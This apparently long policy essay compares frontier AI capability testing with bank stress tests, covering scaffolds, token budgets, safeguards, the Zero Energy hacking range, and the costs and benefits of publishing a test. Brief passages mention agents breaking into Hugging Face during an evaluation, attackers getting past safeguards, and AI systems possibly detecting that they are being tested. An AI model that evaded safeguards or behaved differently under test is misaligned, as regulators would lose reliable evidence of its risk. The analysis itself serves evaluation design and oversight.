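Amodei's plan got a chilly reception outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed it as "regulatory capture," in which an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. The worry extends beyond the right. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks that AI needs regulation but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it.

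A compulsory test could help large developers through both its cost and its content. If testing costs every developer $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in revenue would spend 4 percent of it on testing, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.04 percent. Revenue thresholds like those in the Obernolte-Trahan draft reduce this problem. Anthropic has also offered to supply evaluations and tools that the government could use on the whole industry. These would suit the kind of AI system that Anthropic builds, which runs with classifiers on the company's own servers. A developer that lets users download its trained model cannot protect it that way and might fail a test that treats such classifiers as the normal safeguard.

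The objection is a good reason not to let developers write the test, but it doesn't show that a test is unnecessary. It also doesn't fit all of Anthropic's conduct. Anthropic asked for a government power to block releases even though it was the first company to have its own systems withdrawn, and a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic may still prefer strict, predictable rules to loose ones that the government can use against it at any moment. Large banks had a similar motive for wanting a formula to replace the Fed's discretionary review of their capital plans.

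Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes Amodei's earlier proposal, which compared outside monitoring of Anthropic with bank supervision. Karpf notes that bank regulators are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by the developer has no such power. Under the June order, by contrast, the Commerce Department could impose a drastic penalty but had no published test to justify it.

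## Measuring different AI systems with one evaluation

A government that wants to give every frontier AI developer the same test has to decide what must be the same. In a stress test, the Fed fixes the scenario and the parameters, and only the banks' data vary. AI testers have more to fix, and making one thing equal can make another unequal:

| What the testers hold constant | What may become unequal |
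|---|---|
| Tasks | Practice, because some developers train their systems on similar tasks |
| Wording of the instructions | How well the wording suits each system |
| Tools | How well the tools suit each trained model |
| Amount of text a system may process | Money and time spent |
| Testers' hours | Ability brought out, because testers know some systems better than others |
| Safeguards switched off | Resemblance to the version the public can use |

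In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026), researchers write a score as a function of such choices:

Score = A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B)

M is the trained model and π is the procedure for using it. D is the tasks, I is the information the system sees, E is the environment it works in, H is the software that connects it to its tools, and B is its computing budget. The score describes the whole combination, not M alone. To compare trained models, a tester has to choose the other six entries, and each choice may suit some models better than others.

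### Agent tools

To work on a long task, a trained model needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it instructions, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested how much the scaffold affects performance. Five trained models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered the same 139 questions, which require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Each model tried every question three times with each of three scaffolds. The simplest scaffold let the trained model alternate between thinking and acting. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and the third required a written plan before any action.

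On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points between scaffolds, and GPT-5.5's by only 6. The scaffold with a planner, actor and reviewer did better than the simplest one for Anthropic's models but not for Google's or OpenAI's. A regulator who made that scaffold the standard would unintentionally raise Anthropic's scores relative to the others. The 28-point figure is uncertain because it leaves out runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold, which gave Opus its lowest score on these questions, also had a different web tool.

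*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reports gaps of this size on a public leaderboard for repairing software. Among trained models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst score was 15.6 points. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine, the gap was 29.8 points. Repeat entries of the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so part of the variation is noise or later improvement.

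Two equal scores can also hide different abilities. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems try to reproduce published research. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82.1 percent of 39 tasks with each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks, so it solved six with each scaffold that it failed with the other. Someone who tried both would have solved 38 tasks, or 97 percent. Luck may explain part of the difference, since a second attempt with the same scaffold might also have solved a few more. But a regulator worried about misuse wants to know what a determined user could achieve, and 82 percent understates that.

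Whether a common scaffold is good enough depends on how the regulator uses the score. Starace cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 configurations of trained models, in which changing the scaffold shifted the scores but left the ranking stable. A common scaffold could then identify the most capable system but could not reliably show whether that system exceeds a fixed limit.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, found that even rankings can depend heavily on the scaffold. They analyzed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks and estimated how well each ranking would hold up with other tasks and scaffolds. Their measure, reliability, runs from 0 to 1. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a ranking of trained models approaches:

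Reliability = V ÷ (V + S ÷ n)

V is the variance between the trained models' average performances. S is the variance that comes from how well particular trained models suit particular scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds in the test. If V and S are equal, a test with one scaffold has a reliability of at most 0.5, however many tasks it contains. With three scaffolds, the limit is 0.75.

When Hardy and colleagues treated each trained model and its scaffold as one fixed system, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For trained models alone, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84 depending on the benchmark, and unlimited extra tasks would have added at most 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. Nine of the benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds each, so the estimates of the scaffold effect (S) are rough,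 but the gap between the two sets of figures is large. A regulator can therefore rank complete systems with some confidence, but the trained models inside them with much less.

### Computing budgets and elicitation effort

Language models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a system may use on each task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has long used a limit of 2.5 million tokens for one set of hacking tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the fixed limit makes results comparable over time but understates what the systems can do.

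The understatement can be large. AISI measures a task's length by how long it would take a human expert, and estimates the length at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the token limit to 50 million increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent system, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the most capable systems. If a law restricted systems that can do a full day's hacking work, whether it covered the most capable systems would depend on the token limit.

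In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six trained models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold and budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without. Larger budgets helped a good deal in software engineering and mathematics but little on medical questions, where every system stopped improving within the usual budget. Newer models generally reached higher scores with a large budget. A small common budget therefore understates the strongest systems most, which tends to narrow the gap between them and the rest.

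A common budget may also favor some developers because of how they trained their systems. In *Budget Internalization* (2026), researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per answer. After the training, it scored 34.8 points higher at that limit but 30.2 points lower with 64,000 tokens. A regulator who tested at only one of these limits would conclude that the training had made the system either much more or much less capable, depending on the limit.

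Testers must also decide what to count. Equal numbers of tokens can cost different amounts, and a slower system needs more hours to use them. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) gave every system 10 hours and 5 million weighted tokens. A token the system writes counts twice as much as a new token it reads, and a stored token it rereads counts a tenth as much as a new one. If a new token counts as one, a system that writes 1 million tokens, reads 2 million new ones and rereads 10 million stored ones has used 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 million weighted tokens. A system that only writes reaches the limit after 2.5 million tokens.

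Even when AI systems receive the same allowance, they may use different amounts of it. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two long projects in which the systems spent less than half of their budget for paid computing. It also cites a leaderboard whose organizers prompted GPT-5.5 to continue each time it stopped early. The prompts gave GPT-5.5 extra instructions, but without them the test would partly have measured its tendency to stop early. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that some scaffolds adjust how much a model reasons in ways that a tester cannot correct.

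Hardware also affects scores. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which Anthropic ran one coding benchmark, Terminal-Bench, on six hardware configurations. The score was 6 points higher on the configuration with the most resources than on the one with the least. Terminal-Bench's organizers have since run its tasks with far more computing resources than the tasks need, to find a level at which resource limits no longer affect the results.

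Elicitation effort is harder to equalize because it has no natural unit. Starace notes that METR, an independent evaluator, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two trained models in a major study and less on the others. Spending equal time on each model would have been formally fairer, but engineers who knew one developer's products well would still have gotten better performance from them.

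*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes that testers match the effort of a motivated attacker. It concedes that they have no clear stopping point, because they can always find some way to improve a score. Developers have adopted similar language without specifying how much effort they mean. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives 75 percent on this point to one framework that ties elicitation to attackers' resources but doesn't specify those resources.

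AISI now recommends reporting scores at many budgets instead of one, which shows whether a system was still improving when the test stopped. This does not settle which budget the law should use. If one system leads at a low budget and another at a high one, the regulator must still decide which kind of attacker matters. Cost only partly justifies a low budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that systems solved about 8 percent of its tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, though a reliable estimate requires many runs.

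### An invented example with two AI systems

Suppose a regulator tests two AI systems, with their safeguards off, on the same hacking tasks. It tests them first with a common set of tools and then with the tools each developer built for its own system. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with common tools | 40% | 50% |
| Success rate with the developer's own tools | 70% | 55% |

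B leads by 10 points with the common tools, but A leads by 15 with the developers' own tools. With more tasks, the evaluation would measure both gaps more precisely, but the two results would still disagree. If the law restricts systems that score above 60 percent, neither system is restricted when tested with the common tools, but A is restricted when tested with its developer's tools.

The better measure depends on who might do the damage. If Developer A sells its tools with the system, or outsiders could build equally good ones, an attacker can probably reach 70 percent. If the tools are secret and only the developer's staff can use them, 70 percent describes the danger inside the company. Outsiders can then reach at least 40 percent, and possibly much more, since they can try other tools.

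Developer A has no reason to complain that the common tools do not suit its system. It would object if it were competing for customers on a leaderboard, but in a test of dangerous abilities, a low score keeps it free of restrictions. Banks likewise do not ask the Fed to correct errors that favor them. The regulator therefore has to check for itself whether the tools suit each system.

Safeguards change the ranking again. Suppose that Developer A runs its system on its own servers, where its safeguards stop 95 percent of harmful attempts. Developer B publishes its trained model, and attackers remove the safeguards. If A's safeguards stop easy and difficult attempts equally often, then:

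Success rate in public use = success rate without safeguards × share of attempts that get through

This is 70% × 5% = 3.5% for A and 55% × 100% = 55% for B. A is more capable, but B is more dangerous in public use. Inside Developer A, where staff may work without the safeguards, A is the more dangerous system.

The 3.5 percent applies to a single attempt. If an attacker can make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or 51 percent. Developer A can reduce this chance by closing accounts after a few blocked attempts, so a safeguard evaluation has to cover how A monitors accounts as well as how it blocks requests. If someone finds a method that gets past the safeguards every time, A's success rate in public use rises to 70 percent, above B's.

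### Which differences between developers should count

The banks' disputes suggest a way to sort developers' objections. A difference can legitimately count in judging risk if it changes the danger and the regulator can check it at every developer. A developer is asking for special treatment if it wants credit that the regulator would refuse to another company with the same system and controls.

The evaluation can legitimately consider whether a developer publishes its trained model, because users can remove a published model's safeguards, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) notes. The regulator should therefore judge such a model by its capability without safeguards and after any further training an attacker could afford. That capability may be lower than the frontier's. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*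 finds that two leading open systems, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, match closed ones released four to seven months earlier. An open developer can fairly ask the regulator to take this lag into account. But asking to skip the safeguard evaluation because it cannot control its users is a request for special treatment, since that lack of control is the danger.

Safeguards outside the trained model also count, provided that they work and stay in place. OpenAI says that its Astra system refused 91.5 percent of requests in a test set of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These refusals come from the model's training. Outside the model, OpenAI has added monitoring across conversations and stricter limits for accounts that it considers risky. Such controls should count in a judgment of public risk but not in a capability evaluation, because they do not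 reduce what the trained model can do if someone steals it. A promise to add safeguards later should not count in either.

The refusal rates also show how the pattern in the invented example could arise in practice. Astra is much better at hacking, but 8.5 percent of the forbidden requests to it got through, compared with 41 percent for the weaker system. This does not prove that Astra is safer in public use, because OpenAI chose the requests and because a request that gets through does more harm if the system is better at carrying it out.

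An evaluation can legitimately include agent tools when they come with the system or when attackers could obtain similar ones. A developer should not be able to exclude its own tools by calling them a separate product if customers use them with the system. Tools can also affect how safely a system behaves. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six trained models with and without scaffolds and found that the effect on safety scores varied by benchmark. A safeguard evaluation of the trained model alone may therefore give the wrong result for the product.

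Internal use before release matters because an AI system can do harm before it has any customers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI has said that Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved. Restricting a system to employees reduces the number of people who could misuse it, and a regulator can check who has access. But a developer that wants no test until release is asking the regulator to ignore the period when its staff may run the system with the fewest safeguards.

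Intended use by a particular group is the easiest of these differences for a developer to abuse. A more permissive version for security professionals may be reasonable, since they need help finding flaws to fix. OpenAI offers one through a program called Daybreak, which vets its users and monitors what they do. A regulator can test the vetting and monitoring, but not a claim that a system is "for researchers" if anyone can open an account. Each version should have its own safeguard evaluation, because a good result for the public version is little evidence about the permissive one.

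### The Zero Energy cyber range

On December 1, 2026, AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far. The test uses a simulated network, or cyber range, called Zero Energy, which AISI modeled on a company that does sensitive research. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had planted a weak route for the systems to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security and no planted route.

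AISI tested three systems, all from OpenAI. The table combines success rates with the median times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| System | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

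All three systems attacked the same network, with their own safeguards against hacking switched off and no internet access. The network had automated security controls, but nobody defended it during the attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a mistake in the setup that gave the systems more access to the company's internal network than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a foothold. This head start is unlikely to explain why two systems succeeded and the third failed. But because of it, the test did not measure whether the systems could have broken in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

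The comparison between the systems also depends on the limits of the test. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same success rate when there is no time limit. With a limit of 24 hours, GPT-6 Astra would have failed in more than half of its completed runs, because its median time was 42.6 hours, while GPT-6.2 Astra would still have succeeded in most of its completed runs.

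Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence that the system usually succeeds on this network. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, it would succeed in all twelve runs less than 5 percent of the time. But the runs all repeated a single task, so they provide little evidence of how often the system would succeed on other networks. The range is smaller than most company networks and contains no cloud systems or real users, which gives the system fewer ways in but also less to search through.

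AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra systems "Critical," its highest level of hacking ability. Under OpenAI's definition, one way for a system to reach that level is to carry out new kinds of attack on "hardened targets given only a high level desired goal." The range is good evidence for this criterion, but OpenAI wrote the definition, and another developer could set a different threshold. Zero Energy is also not yet a common evaluation, because AISI has not tested any other developer's systems on it. AISI intends to do so, but the results will be comparable only if it repeats the starting access, budget and prompts, including the mistake, or retests the OpenAI systems under corrected conditions.

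### Statistical limits of the comparison with banks

A dollar of loss means the same thing at every bank, but AI evaluations have no such unit, and different tests of one ability can give very different impressions. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two systems on another set of hacking challenges, in which GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra is better on both tests, but the second suggests it is about two and a half times as good, while the first gives no ratio because Sol scored zero. Neither result measures how much more damage Astra could do, and no common scale exists for comparing hacking with, say, help with making a pathogen.

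Testers sometimes express a system's ability as the number of months by which it trails the frontier. This makes results from different tests easier to compare, but the number still depends on the tasks. AISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind on hacking tests. The American testing body CAISI put the same system about eight months behind on a wider mix of skills, according to Signal and Syntax, a news site. Both figures may be right, but neither measures harm.

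Banks also supply far more data than AI developers. Glasserman and Li had up to 84 quarters of losses for each bank they studied. Ten AI developers that each released two systems a year would need about four years to produce as many observations as one bank. Most of the developers' observations would also lack an outcome to predict. A bank knows when a borrower has defaulted and how much the bank has lost, but after a cyberattack, investigators may never learn whether the attacker used an AI system, which one it was, or whether the attack would have succeeded without it.

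Better incident reports would not be enough, because developers put stronger safeguards on more capable systems. Suppose a regulator used the public success rates of Systems A and B to estimate how capability affects harm. A scores 15 points higher than B with the developers' own tools, but its success rate in public use is 51.5 points lower. A regression on these two systems would show harm falling by 3.4 points for each extra point of capability. Pooling causes the same distortion in the bank example, where the banks' constants take the place of safeguards.

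The remedy for banks was to estimate a fixed effect for each one and then discard it. This is impossible with one observation per developer, because the fixed effects would fit the data perfectly and leave no variation from which to estimate the slope. Five developers with three systems each would give 15 observations for five fixed effects and one slope. But a fixed effect captures only what stays the same across a developer's systems, and a developer may change its safeguards, tools and users with every release.

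AI tests also become outdated faster than loan data. A regulator can compare the share of late mortgages in 2001 with the share in 2021. Only six of AISI's hacking tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and without the 2.5-million-token limit, recent systems succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy range and expected it to stay difficult for longer, but two systems solved it the first time AISI used it. A regulator who replaces a test every year cannot easily tell whether a higher score means a more dangerous system or an easier test.

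The Fed cannot move Bank A's loans to Bank B and repeat the recession, but an AI tester can run one developer's trained model with another's tools, restore the network and try again. A regulator could therefore measure how much of a developer's score comes from its tools, if it paid to test enough combinations. Existing data cover too few combinations for this. *Coding Agents Have Converged*, for example, fitted a separate effect for each of 10 scaffolds and 7 trained models to 20 combinations. The equation explained 98.9 percent of the variation in scores, but it had 16 free parameters for 20 results, so the close fit is weaker evidence than the percentage suggests.

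More experiments of this kind would make the scores more accurate, but they would not show how scores relate to harm. There is no record of past damage from which to calculate a limit, so a regulator who restricts every system that scores above 60 percent has to justify that number by explaining what a system at that level would let an attacker do. A developer whose system scores 61 percent can dispute the explanation, but it has no better data to show that the limit should be 65 percent.

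## Gaming and imitation when the test is published

Until October 2025, the Fed kept most of the equations behind its stress test secret. It feared that banks would use them to lower their projected losses without lowering their risks, or would copy them and stop measuring risk for themselves. A regulator of frontier AI developers would also have to decide how much of its test to publish, with the added difficulty that an AI system may be able to detect when it is being tested.

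### The case for secrecy and the case for disclosure

Suppose a bank has $100 billion to lend and can choose between business loans and property loans. The supervisory model is right about business loans but underestimates the risk of property loans. All the figures are invented.

| | Business loans | Property loans |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly interest | 5% | 6% |
| Loss the Fed projects | 6% | 3% |
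| Loss in a real recession | 6% | 8% |

A bank that doesn't know the Fed's figures might split its lending equally between property loans and other loans. The Fed would project a loss of $4.5 billion, and a real recession would cost the bank $7 billion. If the bank learns the figures, it can move all its money into property loans. Its interest income rises by $0.5 billion a year and its projected loss falls to $3 billion, but its true loss rises to $8 billion. The loss that the test misses doubles, from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Other banks can read the same figures and make the same move, so in a recession they would all lose money on property loans at once.

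Raising capital requirements for everyone would not solve this. If the Fed added five points to every projected loss, the property lender would have enough capital, but a bank with only business loans would need $11 billion to cover a $6 billion loss. Property loans would still require less capital than the safer business loans. Daniel Tarullo, then a Fed governor, warned of this kind of behavior in 2016, when he said full disclosure would let banks "optimize portfolio characteristics based on the parameters of the model."

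But publication also makes the mistake easier to find. Anyone with good data on property loans could tell the Fed that 3 percent is too low, and a bank that makes business loans would have a reason to do so, since its competitors get an undeserved advantage. Kupiec, in *A regulatory stress test to-do list*, argues that confidentiality prevents independent checks of the supervisory models' accuracy. The Federal Reserve adds that investors can judge a bank's risks better if they understand its test result.

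Secrecy also becomes less effective over time. *DFAST monoculture is its own test*, an opinion article on the financial news site Risk.net, cites a 2017 study by the Treasury's Office of Financial Research, which found that banks' loan-loss rates in the Fed's milder scenario predicted their rates in the severe one almost perfectly. A bank that sees such regular results every year can learn a good deal about the equations without seeing them.

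### When secrecy makes a bank too cautious

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) works out when keeping a regulator's model secret does more good than harm. In the paper's theory, a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows exactly what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis, while the regulator has only a rough estimate from its supervisory model. A bank with the safe asset always passes the test. A bank with the risky asset passes if the regulator's estimate is above a pass mark that the bank knows in advance. If the bank fails the test, it must exchange the risky asset for the safe one, and it bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price.

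The bank always prefers the risky asset because other people bear part of the damage in a crisis. Society prefers it only if its value in a crisis is high enough. In one of their examples, the safe asset always pays $1, and the risky asset pays $2 in normal times but less than $1 in a crisis. A bank left with less than $1 causes losses to others. Suppose that a crisis has a probability of 40 percent and that these losses come to $1. Compared with the safe asset, the expected gains are:

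Bank's gain = 0.6 × $2 + 0.4 × value in a crisis − $1

Society's gain = bank's gain − 0.4 × $1

The next table applies these formulas to a weak risky asset, worth 20 cents in a crisis, and a sound one, worth 80 cents. It also gives hypothetical chances of passing the test under a strict and a lenient pass mark.

| | Weak asset | Sound asset |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's gain | 28 cents | 52 cents |
| Society's gain | −12 cents | 12 cents |
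| Chance of passing, strict mark | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of passing, lenient mark | 60% | 90% |

If the regulator reveals its estimate, the bank knows whether it will pass. It buys the risky asset whenever the estimate is high enough and ignores what it knows about the asset's true value. Under the strict mark, it therefore buys the weak asset 30 percent of the time, and society loses 12 cents each time.

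If the regulator keeps its estimate secret, the bank has to weigh the risk of failing. It buys the asset only if:

Chance of passing × bank's gain ≥ chance of failing × cost of failing

Suppose failing costs the bank 20 cents. Under the strict mark, the weak asset has an expected gain of 30% × 28 = 8.4 cents and an expected cost of 70% × 20 = 14 cents, so the bank does not buy it. The sound asset has an expected gain of 36.4 cents and an expected cost of 6 cents, so the bank buys it. Secrecy leads the bank to act on its own knowledge, which is better than the regulator's.

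Now suppose that failing costs $2. The sound asset still offers 36.4 cents, but the expected cost of failing is 60 cents, so the bank turns down an investment that would have benefited everyone. Banks complain about this harm. Leitner and Williams cite evidence that uncertainty about mortgage regulation led banks to make fewer mortgages.

The regulator can fix this by making the test easier. Under the lenient pass mark, the sound asset offers 46.8 cents against an expected cost of 20 cents, so the bank buys it. The weak asset offers 16.8 cents against an expected cost of 80 cents, so the bank still avoids it. Leitner and Williams prove that, in their model, complete secrecy always beats complete disclosure if the regulator can set the pass mark freely.

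That result can fail when one pass mark applies to different banks. Under the lenient mark, a bank that loses only 20 cents by failing would buy the weak asset, because 16.8 cents exceeds its expected cost of 8. The strict mark suits this bank but makes the other one too cautious. Leitner and Williams show that disclosure can be better if the banks' costs of failing differ enough. In the extreme case, half the banks lose nothing by failing and the other half lose everything. Under secrecy, the first half buy every risky asset and the other half buy none. Disclosure doesn't change which assets the first half can get past the test, but it lets the cautious half buy the assets that will pass. This helps society only if the supervisory model is good enough that those assets are worth having on average.

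Failing a test would also hurt some AI developers more than others. A company with one product might not survive, while a conglomerate could rely on its other businesses. If both face the same secret test, the one-product company may hold back a safe system that the conglomerate would have released.

The regulator can also reveal part of what it knows, for example by telling a bank only when an asset passes by a wide margin. A bank that hears nothing then knows that its asset is more likely to fail and becomes more careful. The drawback is that a bank told its asset passes easily can take any risk it likes. Leitner and Williams (2023) conclude that some disclosure may be best if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls are not very costly.

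The theory leaves out the main benefit the Fed expects from disclosure, that outsiders will improve the supervisory models. It also supports hiding only the regulator's estimate, since the bank in the theory knows the rules, the pass mark and the penalty. Anthropic did not know the pass mark in June 2026, and the theory does not support keeping that secret.

### The published test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

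The United States had already tried a fully published stress test, and it failed badly. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders and guarantee them for investors. By mid-2008, they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American home loans. In 1992, Congress had created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to regulate them and told it to base a capital requirement on a stress test. The test took effect in 2002, and both companies had far more capital than it required in all 24 quarters it applied. In September 2008, the government declared them insolvent and took control. They eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

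*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, by Frame, Gerardi and Willen, explains what went wrong. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of mortgage losses and a large rise or fall in interest rates, plus another 30 percent to cover bad management and operational failures. OFHEO based the test's house prices on those in Texas and three neighboring states from 1984 to 1993. It predicted defaults from the age of each loan, its size relative to the value of the house, the probability that the borrower owed more than the house was worth, and a few other features. It estimated the equations on loans made between 1979 and 1997, published every coefficient, and never estimated them again.

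Frame and colleagues ran the published equations on data for the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of their business. They used the actual path of house prices and interest rates, so the choice of scenario could not explain forecast errors. The equations predicted that about 0.5 percent of the loans would default within two years. The actual rate was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008.

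They then re-estimated the equations every quarter with the latest seven years of data, which cut the errors after 2006 by about half. The effect of a small down payment had changed the most. In data from before 2000, a borrower who had financed more than 90 percent of a house was about four times as likely to default as one who had financed less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, the ratio had risen to 16. The next table shows what each version of the equations would have meant for capital under OFHEO's own scenario. The legal minimum capital for these guarantees was 0.45 percent.

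| Equations | Required capital first exceeds the legal minimum | Estimated loss when the government took control |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's originals | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
| Re-estimated, with more data on borrowers and local economies | Near the end of 2007 | 3.70% |

The scenario made matters worse. In it, house prices rose by 2 percent over the first ten quarters, when new loans are most likely to go bad, and later fell by 11 percent from peak to trough. The actual fall was 18 percent. With the actual path of house prices and the best equations, the test would have shown a capital shortage in the second half of 2006, about two years before the collapse. OFHEO also counted only loans that the companies already had, although more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

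Disclosure probably contributed to the neglect. The law required public comment on the test and a rule specific enough for anyone to apply, so changing a coefficient meant amending a published regulation. OFHEO's acting director promised in 1999 that the test would not be "a black box," because the companies needed to predict their requirements. Frame and colleagues think this approach turned the test into a compliance exercise and weakened OFHEO's incentive to improve it and the companies' incentive to measure their own risks.

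But the law did not prevent OFHEO from improving the test. The agency issued technical amendments to the rule in December 2006 and left the old coefficients in place. Its political weakness may have mattered more. OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget, while the two companies spent $172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, it could not spend its initial 2005 budget until its director was replaced. A regulator in that position might well have left the test unchanged even if it had been secret.

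There is little sign that the companies gamed the published equations. If they had bought loans whose risks the equations missed, adding the missing information should have made the forecasts much better. Frame and colleagues found that adding borrowers' credit scores and whether lenders had verified their incomes barely improved the forecasts. Adding local unemployment and county house prices helped more. The companies could still have exploited some feature that isn't in the data. But old coefficients and a mild scenario explain much of the failure, and both would have done the same damage if the equations had been kept secret.

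Publishing the test didn't protect anyone either. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the companies' risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if they met the standard. Outsiders could read OFHEO's equations but not easily re-estimate them, because the companies did not release data on individual loans at the time.

The Fed has left itself more room to update its models than OFHEO had. It must seek comment only on material model changes, and its 2025 proposal defines a model change as a new supervisory model or a conceptual change to an existing one. Re-estimating an old equation with new data would apparently not count. This partly answers Barr's objection that public comment will make the tests stagnate, as long as the Fed does re-estimate its equations.

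### Model monoculture

Bernanke (2013), in *Stress Testing Banks*, gave another reason for withholding the full equations. Banks might stop developing their own models and adopt the Fed's to make the test easier to pass. Every model misses something, so if all banks used the same one, a situation he called a "model monoculture," they would all miss the same thing.

Copying the Fed is a different problem from gaming the test. In the two-asset example, a bank that games the test knows that property loans will lose 8 percent but buys them because the Fed projects a 3 percent loss, whereas a bank that copies the Fed believes the projection. Gaming depends on independent judgment, which a bank loses when it copies. Requiring banks to maintain their own models therefore protects against copying but does not reduce the temptation to game the test.

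Keeping the test secret discourages both gaming and imitation. In a simple extension of their theory, Leitner and Williams find that a bank will pay to investigate its own assets only if the regulator's estimate is secret. But they note that secrecy might instead lead the bank to pay to predict the test result, from which it would learn nothing about its risks.

Economists at the New York Fed checked the stress test results from 2013 to 2015 for signs that banks were copying the Fed's projections. If they were, a bank whose projection was below the Fed's one year should have raised it the next. Liberty Street Economics' *Are BHCs Mimicking the Fed’s Stress Test Results?* (2015) reports no such pattern for loan losses or income before tax. When the Fed had projected higher loan losses than a bank, the bank's own projection fell the following year almost half the time. Banks' revenue projections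 did move toward the Fed's, but the earlier gap explained little of the change. The study covers only two year-to-year changes, and a bank might also move toward the Fed because it has concluded that its own forecast was poor.

Other work from that time found more convergence. An earlier Liberty Street Economics post (2015) showed that the gap between the Fed's and the banks' projections of total income had narrowed. In *Stress Testing Convergence*, Gallardo, Schuermann and Duane (2015) observed that results were converging in some cases and that banks had begun to manage their capital according to the Fed's projections.

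The convergence did not last. Risk.net's *US banks' stress test accuracy worsens in DFAST 2024* reports that the gap between the largest banks' projected capital ratios and the Fed's was the widest in at least six years. In 2026, all 20 banks that published their own results projected smaller loan losses than the Fed did, according to Risk.net's *US banks more optimistic than Fed on loan losses*. Only nine of them projected a smaller fall in their CET1 ratio. The largest gap was at Deutsche Bank's American subsidiary, which projected a fall of 4.8 percentage points while the Fed projected 8.2, according to *DB USA undershoots Fed capital decline by 3.4pp in DFAST 2026*. Some of the other 11 banks may have offset their lower loan losses with lower revenue. *Fed's versus banks' own models in stress testing* (Covas, 2017) found that over the first five years banks were on average more pessimistic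 than the Fed about pre-tax income, particularly because they projected lower revenue.

These gaps show that banks have not copied the Fed's results. They are weaker evidence that banks have not copied its methods, because a bank could borrow the Fed's equations and put more favorable assumptions into them. Almost all of the evidence also comes from the years of secrecy. *DFAST monoculture is its own test* points out that future copying will be harder to detect, because most banks with less than $250 billion in assets no longer have to run their own tests and only the eight most systemically important banks must do so every year.

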